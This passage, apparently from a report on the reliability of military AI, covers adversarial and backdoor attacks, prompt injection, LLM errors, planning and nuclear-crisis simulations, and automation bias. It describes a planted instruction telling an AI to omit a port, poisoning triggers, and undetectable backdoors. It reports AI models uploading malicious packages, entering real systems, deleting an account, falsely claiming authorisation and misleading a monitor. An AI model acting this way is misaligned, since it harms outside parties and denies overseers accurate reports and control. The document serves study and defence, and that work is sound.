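The most widely studied defence is adversarial training. At each step of training, developers search for the small change that most raises the model's loss on an image, then train the model on the altered image with its correct label. In symbols, they look for the internal numbers *θ* that achieve

min over *θ* of the average of [ max *L*(*f*_θ(*x* + *δ*), *y*), subject to ‖*δ*‖ ≤ *ε* ].

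Adversarial training is slower than ordinary training because each step includes an attack. It also lowers accuracy on ordinary images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) measured this loss of accuracy for 186 defended models from a public leaderboard, using standard collections of everyday pictures. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain small images in 10 and 100 classes, and ImageNet has larger images in 1,000 classes. "Robust accuracy" is the share of images a model still classifies correctly under a standard set of four attacks.

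| Test | Largest change to any brightness value | Most robust model, ordinary images | Most robust model, under attack | Best undefended model, ordinary images | Average cost of defence, same architecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.3% | 99.5% | 7.9 points |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 75.1% | 44.8% | 96.1% | 14.0 points |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 78.8% | 62.1% | 91.0% | 8.5 points |

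The last column is the fairest measure of what is lost by defending a model, because it compares defended and undefended models with the same design, while the best undefended models often have better designs. An undefended model typically gets almost nothing right under these attacks, so 62% on ImageNet is a large improvement. But that figure is an upper limit, since a better attack could only lower it. The newest models on the leaderboard date from 2024, and none of these tests used patches or overhead imagery.

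Whether the defence is worth the accuracy it loses on ordinary images depends on how often attackers alter images. Suppose an undefended model is right on 87% of ordinary images and none of the altered ones, while a defended model is right on 79% of ordinary images and 62% of altered ones. The defended model gets more images right overall only if attackers have altered more than about 11% of them. A commander might still prefer it at a much lower rate, because the altered images would probably be the ones that show launchers.

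Adversarial training also prepares a model only for the kinds of change its developers thought of. The National Academies found in 2023 that defences built against known attacks were not effective against new ones, and that researchers didn't understand the trade-off between robustness and performance even on standard test sets.

A certified defence offers a mathematical guarantee that no change below a certain size can alter the answer. In one common method, randomised smoothing, the system makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to each and takes the model's most frequent answer. If that answer wins a share *p* of the votes, no change smaller than

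*R* = *σ*Φ⁻¹(*p*)

can overturn it. Here *σ* is the strength of the noise, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of its squared changes to each brightness value. In practice the system has to estimate *p* from a limited number of copies, so the guarantee holds with high probability and not with certainty.

With *σ* = 0.25, *p* = 0.9 and pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, *R* is 0.32. A change of that size, spread evenly over the 150,528 values in the earlier picture, alters each by only a fifth of one brightness step out of 255. A patch 14 pixels wide that moved every value beneath it by half the scale would make a change of size about 12, far outside the guarantee.

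Doubling the noise doubles *R* only if the winning label keeps the same share of votes on the noisier copies, and a vehicle a few pixels wide soon disappears as the noise increases. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) consider smoothing as a remedy for hidden tampering and warn that the necessary noise could make a classifier useless even on clean inputs. The method is also slow because the model has to process every image many times.

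### What came out of GARD

DARPA's main effort against such attacks was the Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD) programme. It started from the premise that existing defences protected only against specific, predefined attacks (DARPA 2019). According to budget documents quoted by DefenseScoop, those defences were "brittle" because of weak testing and a narrow focus on individual attacks.

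GARD's clearest public results are testing tools. DARPA's *Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception* lists Armory, a virtual testbed, and the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a collection of software for developers and researchers. Hartnett and colleagues used the toolbox to make their desert patches. Turek said in 2024 that GARD had built "state-of-the-art defenses" and had given some of its tools to the Pentagon's AI office. He gave no figures, so his remarks don't show how much protection a fielded detector gained. DARPA has since begun SABER, a programme for red-teaming battlefield AI.

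### Instructions hidden in documents

An attacker can also give a language model an adversarial input, using words instead of pixels. The model takes in the user's request and the documents it is working on as one stream of text. Developers train models to follow the request and treat the documents only as material to work on, but this learned separation sometimes fails. If a document contains a sentence worded as an instruction, the model may follow it. Security researchers call this prompt injection.

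Suppose an analyst asks a model to summarise forty captured reports, and one of them contains a line telling any AI system to leave out a certain port. The summary may omit the port and still read well. If the model can also search databases or send messages, the same trick could make it take an unwanted action.

Planted instructions can reach a model even on a network isolated from the internet, because intelligence agencies deliberately bring in documents that their adversaries wrote. Filters can catch some of these instructions, but text has no natural equivalent of *ε*, the bound on how much an attacker can change an input, and a small change in wording can reverse a sentence's meaning. Restricting what the model can do without approval limits the damage from actions those instructions trigger, but it doesn't recover information, such as a port, that they cause the model to omit.

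### Poisoned data and backdoors

An attacker who can't alter a model's inputs may still be able to influence its training data, sometimes without breaching any computer. An army that knows when satellites pass overhead can use camouflage and concealment to control what they photograph, and those pictures may later become training examples. The National Academies recommend that the US Air Force study this scenario.

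A backdoor is hidden behaviour planted in a model that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for American intelligence agencies, gives an example in *The IC is Reigning-in Trojan AI Intruders*. A model that tells soldiers from civilians by their fatigues could have a backdoor that makes it treat anyone with a military patch as a civilian. To plant it, an attacker could add pictures of soldiers wearing the patch, labelled "civilian", to the training data. Training then adjusts the model to use the patch, as it can adjust a model to use the mud under a tank. According to the National Academies, the labels stay correct in subtler attacks.

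Such a model passes ordinary tests because the test images don't contain the trigger. Its precision and recall on them may match a clean model's, however many images the testers use. Testers also can't try every possible trigger. If the trigger is a five-word phrase from a vocabulary of 50,000 words, there are about 3 × 10²³ possibilities, and testing them all at a million a second would take ten billion years.

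Testing a model with phrases similar to the trigger doesn't help much in finding a backdoor either. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) gave backdoored models such phrases, and the models generally behaved normally.

The study's main result is about how much data an attacker has to poison. Earlier researchers had assumed it was a fixed percentage of the training set, such as 0.1%. That would make large models safer, because they train on more text and an attacker would have to poison more of it. For a model with 13 billion parameters (internal numbers), 0.1% of the text would be about 155,000 documents of the length used in the study.

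Souly and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and elsewhere trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data, each containing a trigger followed by gibberish. The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. The largest models had trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of their training data.

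A backdoor that makes a model produce gibberish is fairly harmless, and much simpler than one that leaves a particular port out of summaries. But when the researchers poisoned the later training that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, whether the trigger made the model comply again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, not their percentage. In a separate test, further training on clean text gradually weakened a backdoor that switched the model's language from English to German.

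The commercial models now on classified networks are almost certainly much larger than 13 billion parameters, and the study doesn't show whether the number stays constant at that size. If it does, a bigger training set gives little protection. An adversary can plant text on the public web pages these models are trained on, long before anyone installs a copy on a classified network.

### The search for backdoors

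IARPA's TrojAI programme, which began work in 2020, tried to find backdoors in finished models. It concentrated on these because agencies often get models from outside suppliers and can't inspect the training data. Research teams built detectors, and official testers ran them on a sealed collection of clean and backdoored models. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes two main methods.

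Weight analysis looks for unusual statistical patterns in a model's internal numbers without running the model. It is quick and works best on small models when the tester has clean and backdoored ones to compare. In large networks, the traces of a backdoor are often too faint to find. Trigger inversion starts from a suspicious answer and searches for an input pattern that consistently produces it. It takes far more computing power than weight analysis but was arguably more successful, especially as models grew.

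Testers scored the detectors by AUC, the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen backdoored model as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. A perfect detector scores 1.0 and guessing scores 0.5. In a 2024 round with language models, the best detectors from four teams scored 1.0.

Every trigger in those models worked more than 95% of the time. The testers then tried the four detectors on 12 models with less reliable backdoors. Some scores fell sharply, and the worst was close to random guessing. Twelve models is a small sample, and in an earlier round on question answering the typical drop was under 0.05. But an attacker may have good reason to choose a less reliable backdoor, since it needs fewer poisoned examples. If a trigger works 30% of the time and the attacker can try it ten times, the chance of at least one success is 97%.

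The programme also found what it calls natural Trojans, which are weaknesses that a clean model learns in training and that an attacker can exploit much like a planted trigger. A model might learn to associate cows with grass, for example. Detectors often raised false alarms over such models. Natural and planted triggers may have the same effect on someone relying on the model's answer, but investigators need to tell them apart because a planted trigger points to sabotage, while a natural one points to poor training data.

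Even after finding a backdoor, researchers still can't remove it completely without damaging the model's normal performance, and they can't be sure that a repaired model is clean, according to Reese and colleagues. Detectors also tended to overfit the models they were trained on, and moving a method from images to text took considerable work. Reese and colleagues call large language models a "security crisis", and they list agentic AI and models with more than seven billion parameters among the areas the programme covered only partly or not at all. So a buyer can learn little about today's largest commercial models from TrojAI's best scores.

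### Backdoors that no feasible search can find

Goldwasser and colleagues proved that some backdoors would defeat any practical detector, so improved versions of TrojAI's detectors would miss them too. In their proof, the attacker is a dishonest company that trains a model for a customer. The company keeps a secret key, which lets it alter any input very slightly and get whatever answer it wants. The customer doesn't have the key, and without it no feasible calculation can distinguish the model from one with no backdoor.

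One version of the proof uses digital signatures, short codes that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The company adds a hidden component that checks tiny details of the input for a valid signature. The component changes the model's answer if it finds one and otherwise leaves the answer as it is. An inspector would have to forge a signature to find any input on which the original and altered models differ. Even seeing examples of altered inputs wouldn't let the inspector make a new one.

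That version applies to any classifier, but only if the inspector can only submit inputs and see answers. The proof for an inspector who can read the whole model applies only to much simpler systems.

| What the inspector can see | Models covered | Problem assumed to be infeasible |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs and answers | Any classifier | Forging a digital signature |
| The full model and its training data | Models built on random Fourier features, a method that transforms the input with randomly chosen waves | Certain problems about lattices, regular grids of points in many dimensions |
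| The full model and its training data | Random networks with one hidden layer | Finding a small, fully connected group hidden in a large random network |

In the last two cases, the company follows the agreed training method on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers the method uses. All three results assume that the company is dishonest and that the inspector's computing power is limited. None proves that someone can hide a backdoor in this way from an inspector who has the full weights of a modern image detector or language model, or that anyone has hidden one in a military system.

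The proof also undermines robustness tests. A dishonest company could deliver a model that no feasible test can distinguish from a robust one, even though the company can produce an adversarial version of every input. The signature-based backdoor can survive a little extra training by the customer. A better remedy is for the customer to supply the random numbers and require proof that the company followed the agreed method. But this is expensive, and it works poorly when the customer is paying for the company's expertise in choosing the method.

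Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, shows that an attacker who can only poison data is in a weaker position. If a model learns a complicated trigger rule only from the attacker's labelled examples, a defender with the same number of labelled examples could run the same training process and learn the rule too. If the rule is too hard for any feasible process to learn, the attacker can't plant it this way.

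The proof assumes that the defender has the full model and a representative set of inputs labelled by whether they activate the backdoor. These conditions would be hard to meet in practice, because a defender who has never seen the trigger has no such set. The result also applies only to reconstructing the rule, not to detecting that a backdoor exists. Still, it suggests that a dishonest supplier is a more serious threat than an outsider who slips documents into the training data, because the supplier can write a secret directly into the model's weights or tamper with the random numbers.

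### Whether secrecy protects a model

One argument for secrecy is that most attacks on a model's inputs work best with a copy of the model. Woo and Lee had a copy when they designed their patches. The National Academies concluded that attacks requiring unrestricted access to a model are unlikely to be practical against fielded systems with normal protections. Secrecy also denies the attacker feedback. An army that paints a pattern on its launchers doesn't see the detector's scores, and may not learn whether the pattern worked until the launchers are attacked.

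The attacker can, however, build a similar model and design the attack against it. Models trained on similar data often rely on similar features, so an input that defeats one may defeat another. Researchers call this transfer. *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Against Aerial Detection* (2022) reported that patches designed to hide aircraft also worked on detectors whose details the attacker didn't know. For radar images, *Towards Assessing the Synthetic-to-Measured Adversarial Vulnerability of SAR ATR* found that an improved method raised the average success rate against three target models from 26% to 35%. These attacks were simulated and about two thirds still failed, but an army with thirty launchers could gain a lot from hiding ten of them.

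Some of the material an adversary needs to build a substitute model is public. NGA, which runs Maven's image models, helped assemble xView, an open collection of labelled satellite images in 60 classes. Hartnett and colleagues used xView to train one of their detectors. The companies that supply language models to classified networks also sell models to the public, and an adversary can practise attacks on those. It is not known how closely the public and classified versions match.

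Secrecy gives even less protection against poisoning, because the attacker acts before the model reaches the secret network. Once the model is there, fewer people can look for the backdoor. IARPA published TrojAI's test models and a leaderboard to attract outside researchers, and Reese and colleagues call that openness crucial for developing strong defences, though they had hoped for more participation. Kaneko's method of recovering a trigger requires the model's weights and examples of the trigger in use, both of which would be secret on a classified network. Analysts who found such examples in one compartment might not be allowed to show them to a team using the same model in another.

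Kerckhoffs's principle in cryptography holds that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. The owner can replace a leaked key in minutes, but a detector has no equivalent to a key. If an enemy steals its weights or builds a good enough substitute, the owner has to train a new model, and the same adversarial patches may work on that one too.

Keeping a model's weights secret still makes it harder to attack, and there is little reason to publish the weights of a weapon's target detector. But cleared testers can attack the detector with full access to it. If it fails their test, it is safe in the field only as long as no enemy builds or steals a similar model.

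## How language models fail in intelligence and planning work

A language model summarizing intelligence reports can omit a port, invent one, accept a false premise in a question about one, or list different ports when asked again. These errors can occur even when no adversary has hidden an instruction in the documents. They are harder to count than a detector's false alarms because the same reports can have many acceptable summaries, which leaves a tester without a single correct answer to compare against.

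### Inventions, omissions and mistaken questions

A language model writes a reply one word or part of a word at a time, choosing each piece from the likely continuations of the text so far. The most likely answer is usually right when the user's documents or the training data state the fact clearly. Otherwise it may be only a plausible guess, and the model may give a date or a unit number that appears in no document, a failure engineers call hallucination.

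Published hallucination rates go out of date quickly. Kane and Chaudhry cite HalluLens, a 2025 benchmark on which leading models hallucinated on 27% to 85% of short factual questions and invented answers about nonexistent things up to 94% of the time. Those models are now several generations old. They also had to answer from memory, whereas the assistants in the Maven Smart System work on documents that users upload. A model can still misreport a document it is given, but it has less need to guess.

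Omissions from a summary are harder to catch than invented facts. Suppose a set of reports contains 25 facts that a commander needs, and a summary gives 20 of them correctly and nothing else, for a precision of 100% and a recall of 80%. A reader can check each of the 20 statements against its source, but someone has to read all the reports to find the missing five, which is the work the summary was meant to save. Two analysts may also disagree about which facts belong on the list of 25, so the measured omission rate depends partly on who drew up the list.

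A third kind of error starts with a false assumption in the user's question. For example, an analyst might ask why a brigade moved north on Tuesday when it had not moved. The model should correct the mistake, but it may instead offer plausible reasons for the move. This can happen because an explanation is the most likely text to follow a request for one, and because developers train models partly on people's ratings of replies, which can reward agreement. The analyst may then treat the answer as evidence that the brigade moved, even though the answer only repeats the assumption in the question.

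### One correct answer and many

A model can give two different answers to the same question, because the software usually picks among likely next words with some randomness. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Google researchers Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) measured this effect on tasks that most people find easy, such as counting how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. They gave 18 models 544 prompts, arranged in families of four close variants.

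The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the prompts correctly on a single try. Given several tries, they succeeded at least once on every family of prompts, so they had the necessary ability. But when the researchers required correct answers across repeated tries and close variants, the five models' scores averaged 86% and ranged from 80.5% to 92%. Across all 18 models, the gap between succeeding at least once and succeeding consistently ranged from 8 to 80 percentage points.

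Kelly and colleagues built the exam from questions that at least one of five models had got wrong in spring 2026, so it overstates how often models fail on easy questions. This selection doesn't explain the drop from about 97% to 86%, because both scores come from the same prompts. Pictures caused 73% of the wrong answers, and giving a model more time to reason helped much less with pictures than with text. Analysts should probably trust a model's answer about a map less than its answer about a written report.

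Running a model several times and taking the majority answer removes some of these errors. If each run is right 97% of the time and the errors are independent, two or more of three runs will be wrong about 0.3% of the time. But if the model misreads an ambiguous sentence the same way every time, all three runs will give the same wrong answer.

### Errors over long tasks

An AI agent has more chances to make an error in a longer task. If it gets each step right with probability *p* and the steps are independent, its chance of completing *n* steps without an error is *pⁿ*.

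| Accuracy per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

An agent that is right on 99% of steps therefore has about a 37% chance of completing 100 steps without a mistake. Tasks of this length are no longer unusual. In one of the 2026 incidents described below, a model took 1,881 actions in a single run.

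Real steps are rarely independent, though, and the formula can overestimate or underestimate how often an agent completes a task. Errors often share a cause. An agent that misreads its instructions may get every step of one task wrong and every step of the next 99 tasks right. Its average accuracy per step is still 99%, but it completes 99% of tasks, not the 37% the formula predicts. An agent can also repair its mistakes. If it repairs half of them, its effective accuracy rises to 99.5% per step, and its chance of finishing 100 steps correctly rises to 61%.

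Each step a model takes becomes part of the text it continues from, so a bad decision can make the next one worse. Anthropic (2026) measured this "momentum effect" in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. The researchers replayed a 2026 incident in which a model was attacking computers outside its task, and inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped 90% of the time when the reminder came immediately before its next action, 55% of the time when one step of its own activity came in between, and 40% of the time when three steps did.

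A model's score on single steps is therefore a poor guide to how well it does long tasks. Testers have to run those tasks from start to finish, which takes more time and yields fewer results.

### The Air Force's planning experiments

The US Air Force has tested AI on military planning in a series of experiments called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). Software and human crews produced "courses of action" for similar problems, and the Air Force assessed which were usable. A course of action is an outline plan, such as which aircraft should attack a target, by what route and with what support. Companies supplied most of the tools, and it is unclear how many contained language models.

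After the first experiment, in April 2025, officials said that crews with AI tools produced three times as many valid solutions and that machine errors were "on par with human error", according to Breaking Defense. The second, in July 2025, involved matching aircraft and weapons to targets. A Space Force general told reporters that the software took about eight seconds to produce ten plans, while human crews took 16 minutes to produce three. That is 400 times as many plans per minute, the speed-up Breaking Defense (2025) reported.

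Some of the plans would not have worked. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, the general gave the example of a plan that chose an infrared-guided weapon for a target under cloud. The aircraft, weapon and target in such a plan can all be real, but the plan fails because it leaves out one condition. The general partly blamed the two-week schedule, which left too little time to build in checks.

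The U.S. Air Force's official account, *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, was more favourable. It reported that the software was about as accurate as people, and that in one case a single change to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%. Two companies' tools each produced over 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. If 70% were valid, 6,000 solutions would include 1,800 invalid ones, and a crew reading them all within the hour would have 0.6 seconds for each.

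In the third experiment, in September 2025, American, Canadian and British personnel took about 19 minutes to come up with courses of action, and 48% of these were viable and tactically valid. The best AI tool took under a minute, and 97% of its courses of action met the same standard. Colonel John Ohlund, who led the project, said his team saw no hallucinations, according to Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, an Air Force account published in January 2026.

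Ohlund gave several reasons for caution in an interview for Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organisers had deliberately given people problems outside their normal training, with about 20 pages of unfamiliar documents and an hour to work. The company behind the best tool had cleaned up the data and rewritten the documents in a form its software could use. None of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use.

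The 97% is also the best tool's score, and the Air Force didn't publish the other tools' scores or the number of plans. If six tools each produced usable plans 90% of the time and judges scored 30 plans from each, the best score would typically be about 97% by luck alone. The experiment also doesn't show whether the tools had learned to allow for cloud, because the simulation couldn't fully include weather and staff entered its effects by hand as airfield closures and delays.

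Generating courses of action is only one of 13 steps in the Air Force's model for developing an executable plan. If software did each step correctly 97% of the time and errors were independent, about 67% of plans would have no mistakes.

The Air Force has since run another experiment, which Edwards (2026) reported in September in *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment*. In the official account, *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, Henley does not report what share of the plans were usable, but describes a process for moving proven tools from unclassified trials onto classified networks. That move is a distribution shift, because the earlier trials used unclassified approximations of the weapon and sensor data that the tools would process on classified networks.

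### Simulated nuclear crises

Researchers outside government have tested how language models handle decisions about war. In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games, with 329 turns in all. On each turn, both sides wrote an assessment and a forecast, announced what they intended to do, and secretly chose an action. The 30 possible actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The game occasionally replaced a chosen action with a more extreme one to simulate an accident.

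Claude used tactical nuclear weapons, or went further, in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. Both sides made nuclear signals, such as alerts, in 95% of games. All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it once, and the accident rule caused the other two after GPT-5.2 had chosen a lesser nuclear step. No model chose any of the eight options for conceding something, even when losing.

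Each of those percentages is based on only 14 appearances per model, counting both sides when a model played itself. The most informative result is that GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons in all eight of its appearances with a deadline but in only one of the six without. Only some scenarios had deadlines, and other features of those scenarios may have contributed to the difference. Still, someone who had tested the model only in games without deadlines would have thought it cautious.

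*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), a study by CSIS and the company Scale AI, used single questions instead of a game. International relations specialists wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about how far to escalate a crisis. The researchers turned the scenarios into 9,514 prompts by changing which country the model advised and adding sentences about the stakes. They gave each of eight models every prompt five times, shuffling the multiple-choice options each time.

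In the escalation scenarios, the models recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons in 8% to 23% of answers, depending on the model. Nearly all of these were threats, and each model recommended nuclear use in less than 2% of answers. A model gave the same answer in all five runs for only 43% of escalation prompts. For 24% of these prompts, it chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. If two planning teams asked the same model the same question, it might recommend a nuclear threat to only one of them.

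The researchers ran the models at a setting that allows a good deal of randomness. An operator could reduce the randomness to get more repeatable answers, but this would mostly hide the model's lack of a clear preference. Repeatable answers also aren't necessarily restrained. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most consistent of the eight models in escalation scenarios and also recommended nuclear use most often.

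Changes to the question also affected how often models chose nuclear options. They did so in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and about 10% when advising the United States. Some of that difference may be justified, since countries have different nuclear doctrines. Adding sentences that described a threat to the state's survival and mentioned a nuclear strike as a possible response raised one model's rate by 8 points, which is harder to justify. According to Jensen and colleagues, *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) found that some models recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese instead of English.

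Both main studies tested GPT-5.2. It used nuclear weapons in most of its games but recommended their use in fewer than 2% of its answers to single questions. Part of the difference comes from the length of the games, which averaged about 16 turns. A 2% chance of nuclear use on each turn gives a 28% chance of at least one use in 16 turns. The rest presumably comes from the different rules and from the hostility that builds up as players respond to each other's moves.

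That contrast supports the main objection to these studies, that games differ from real deployments. Payne's models had sole command of a country and an opponent to beat, whereas a planning assistant drafts options for a staff that can ignore them. Jensen and colleagues acknowledge that their questions don't approximate real use and left out options such as consulting allies or asking for more information. When they offered "none of the above" in a sample of escalation questions, models chose it 19% of the time.

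Neither study compared the models with people on the same task. Lamparth and colleagues made that comparison in 2024, using a simulated crisis between the United States and China without nuclear options, and found that models could be more aggressive than national security experts. Those models are now obsolete, and the models in the 2026 studies also have successors. The Pentagon aims to field new models within 30 days of their release, so such studies will usually describe versions that are about to be replaced.

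The studies are therefore weak evidence of what a fielded system would advise in a real crisis. They are better evidence that a model's advice can change with a deadline, an added sentence or a second run, because they compare the same model's answers within the same test.

### Tests that reached the real internet

A model may also act differently when the text makes clear that it is in a game. In 2026 the opposite happened in Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, where the company found four incidents of models treating real systems as part of an exercise. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the first three.

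All four began with a "capture the flag" task, in which a model must break into a practice computer and find hidden text. According to the instructions, the model was in a simulation with no internet access, but a set-up error had left the internet connected. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library from which programmers install most Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, probably all belonging to security companies that scan new packages. One company's system leaked its login details, and the model used them to enter the company's live database.

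Throughout the run, the model's written reasoning mostly described its surroundings as simulated. Anthropic at first accepted this explanation and treated the incidents as closer to operational failures. It later tested the explanation by showing each piece of evidence from the run, on its own, to fresh copies of the same model. The copies classified 79% of the pieces as signs of a real system. During the incident, the model's reasoning clearly identified such signs after only 1% of its actions.

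The researchers then replayed the run from just before the model committed to the upload, adding stronger signs that the internet was real. The share of replays in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it went ahead with the upload stayed at about 45%. Anthropic concluded that the model's reasoning was biased towards finishing the task, and that its own claims about what the model believed had been too strong. The reasoning also misled one of Anthropic's automated monitors, which flagged about 1% of the model's actions when it could read the reasoning and about 50% when it couldn't.

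Claude Opus 4.7 made a different mistake when it found a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target. Its reasoning described the company's users as real, but it still downloaded their data and deleted an account. When researchers asked in replays whether it had authorisation, it said yes 75% of the time. When they followed up by asking who had granted the authorisation and whether it covered a real company's systems, the model conceded every time that the authorisation did not. Its answer depended heavily on how the researchers put the question, so a model's agreement with its questioner can also spoil an investigation.

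Other developers and testers had similar trouble. OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported in August that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during a test in which the institute had deliberately given it access.

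Anthropic has since rebuilt the situation as a simulation and run it 150 times. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1, which are both newer. In every harmful run, the model's reasoning described the systems or the people involved as fake. This time that description was correct, which makes the results hard to interpret.

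Suppose a model treats a share *s* of situations as fake. It does harm in a share *h*_f of those and a share *h*_r of the ones it treats as real. The overall rate of harm is

*s* × *h*_f + (1 − *s*) × *h*_r.

If *h*_f is 40%, *h*_r is zero and the model treats three quarters of test runs as fake, testers will measure a rate of 30%. In the field, the rate would be 0.4% if the model treated 1% of real situations as fake, and 20% if it treated half of them as fake. Testers can't tell from their result which field rate is closer to the truth, because *s* depends on the situations the model encounters in use.

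A test can also understate how much harm a model would do. A model that behaves well whenever it recognises a test, but does harm in 10% of the situations it treats as real, would get a perfect score on a test it always recognised. Anthropic lists this as one reason pre-release checks may become less reliable as models improve.

Military exercises are especially hard to tell apart from real operations, because armed forces design them to look real and often run both on the same equipment. A model on an isolated network also can't check the news to see whether a war has started. Clear labels can help. When Anthropic's researchers added a line stating that the model had reached a live computer on the public internet, Mythos 5 never uploaded the package by its original route, although in 22% of replays it searched for a simulated way to do so. But labels must be correct, and in all four incidents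 the instructions wrongly stated that the model had no internet access.

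## Human approval as the last check

Armed forces usually answer worries about machine errors by pointing out that a person approves every strike. Pentagon Directive 3000.09, the American policy on autonomous weapons, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. It sets no minimum time for a decision, so a reviewer may approve a target after studying it for a day or glancing at it for ten seconds.

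### What a reviewer needs

To catch a machine's error, a reviewer needs time to look, evidence that doesn't come from the machine or its sources, the authority to stop the action, and some knowledge of where the machine tends to fail.

Reviewers run short of time when software makes target lists faster than people can check them. If 20 reviewers have to check 1,000 targets, each has 100 hours of work at two hours per target, or a little over eight hours at ten minutes per target. If the commander wants the list tomorrow, the reviewers get ten minutes per target, however long the older procedure took.

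More reviewers don't help much if they all look at the same evidence. Suppose 20 of the 1,000 targets are wrong, 15 because of outdated records and five because a detector misread an image. A reviewer who sees only the record and the image might catch 90% of the detector's mistakes but none of the outdated records, which leaves 15.5 wrong targets on average. A second reviewer with the same evidence lowers that to about 15. A second reviewer who has a new photograph of each site, and catches half the outdated records with it, lowers it to about eight.

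A data-fusion platform can hide this problem. Three reports that identify a building as a barracks look like three pieces of evidence, but they are only one if two were copied from the first.

The approver's authority depends partly on how the system is set up. Some systems act only if a person consents, while others act unless a person objects in time, so a slow or confused operator blocks the first kind but not the second. Rank also matters, because an analyst who is entitled to question a target may still hesitate to delay a general's target list on the first night of a war.

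People learn a system's weak points mostly from its test results, which operators of classified systems often can't see in full. An operator who has seen only successful demonstrations of a detector has no reason to look harder at snowy images, even if tests showed that the detector does badly in snow.

### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. They may overlook a problem because the machine raised no alarm, or act on a false alarm even though other evidence contradicts it.

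In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) tested 80 students on a simulated flight task. Some had a computer aid that was usually right, and the rest had to watch the instruments themselves. When the aid failed to announce an event, the students using it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for the students without it. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, students followed it in about 65% of cases, although the instruments showed that it was wrong.

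An aid can still be worth having if it rarely misses anything. Suppose people respond to every event the aid announces and to 59% of those it misses. They will do better than unaided people only if the aid catches more than about 93% of events. With an aid that catches 90%, they would respond to 95.9% of events, slightly fewer than they would without it.

Professionals make these mistakes too. In *Automation Bias* (1998), Mosier and colleagues put 25 airline pilots in a simulator that gave a false warning of an engine fire. Every pilot who got the warning shut down the engine, although the other indicators looked normal. Many later remembered another sign of fire that had not been there.

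Holbrook and colleagues (2024) came closer to a military task in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*. In two experiments with more than 500 people, participants briefly saw images marked as enemies or civilians, then recalled which was which and decided whether to fire a missile. A robot then gave a randomly generated opinion. Participants usually changed their minds when the robot disagreed. They were right about 70% of the time before hearing the robot and about 50% afterwards.

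Random advice is an extreme test, because a deployed detector is usually better than chance and following it is often correct. Still, most participants deferred to the robot with no evidence that its advice was good.

The largest study, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2024), had 9,000 adults in nine countries identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, with advice from either a human analyst or an AI system. People with the least experience of AI tended to distrust it slightly. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and this overreliance levelled off among those who knew the most. If soldiers behave the same way, a short introductory course could make them rely on AI too much.

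These experiments used students, airline pilots and members of the public, not trained targeting staff. Military staff may have better habits, but they also work under more pressure, and their mistakes can go unnoticed for much longer.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Official reviews of the Patriot, an American air defence missile system, describe how this happened in combat. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen. Patriot's software classified each radar track by features such as its speed, height and course, using fixed rules written by engineers rather than machine learning. Investigators could therefore work out which rule had fired and why, which is much harder with a trained model. But the crews were in a similar position to someone using a model, because they had a label on a screen and little time to decide whether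 to believe it.

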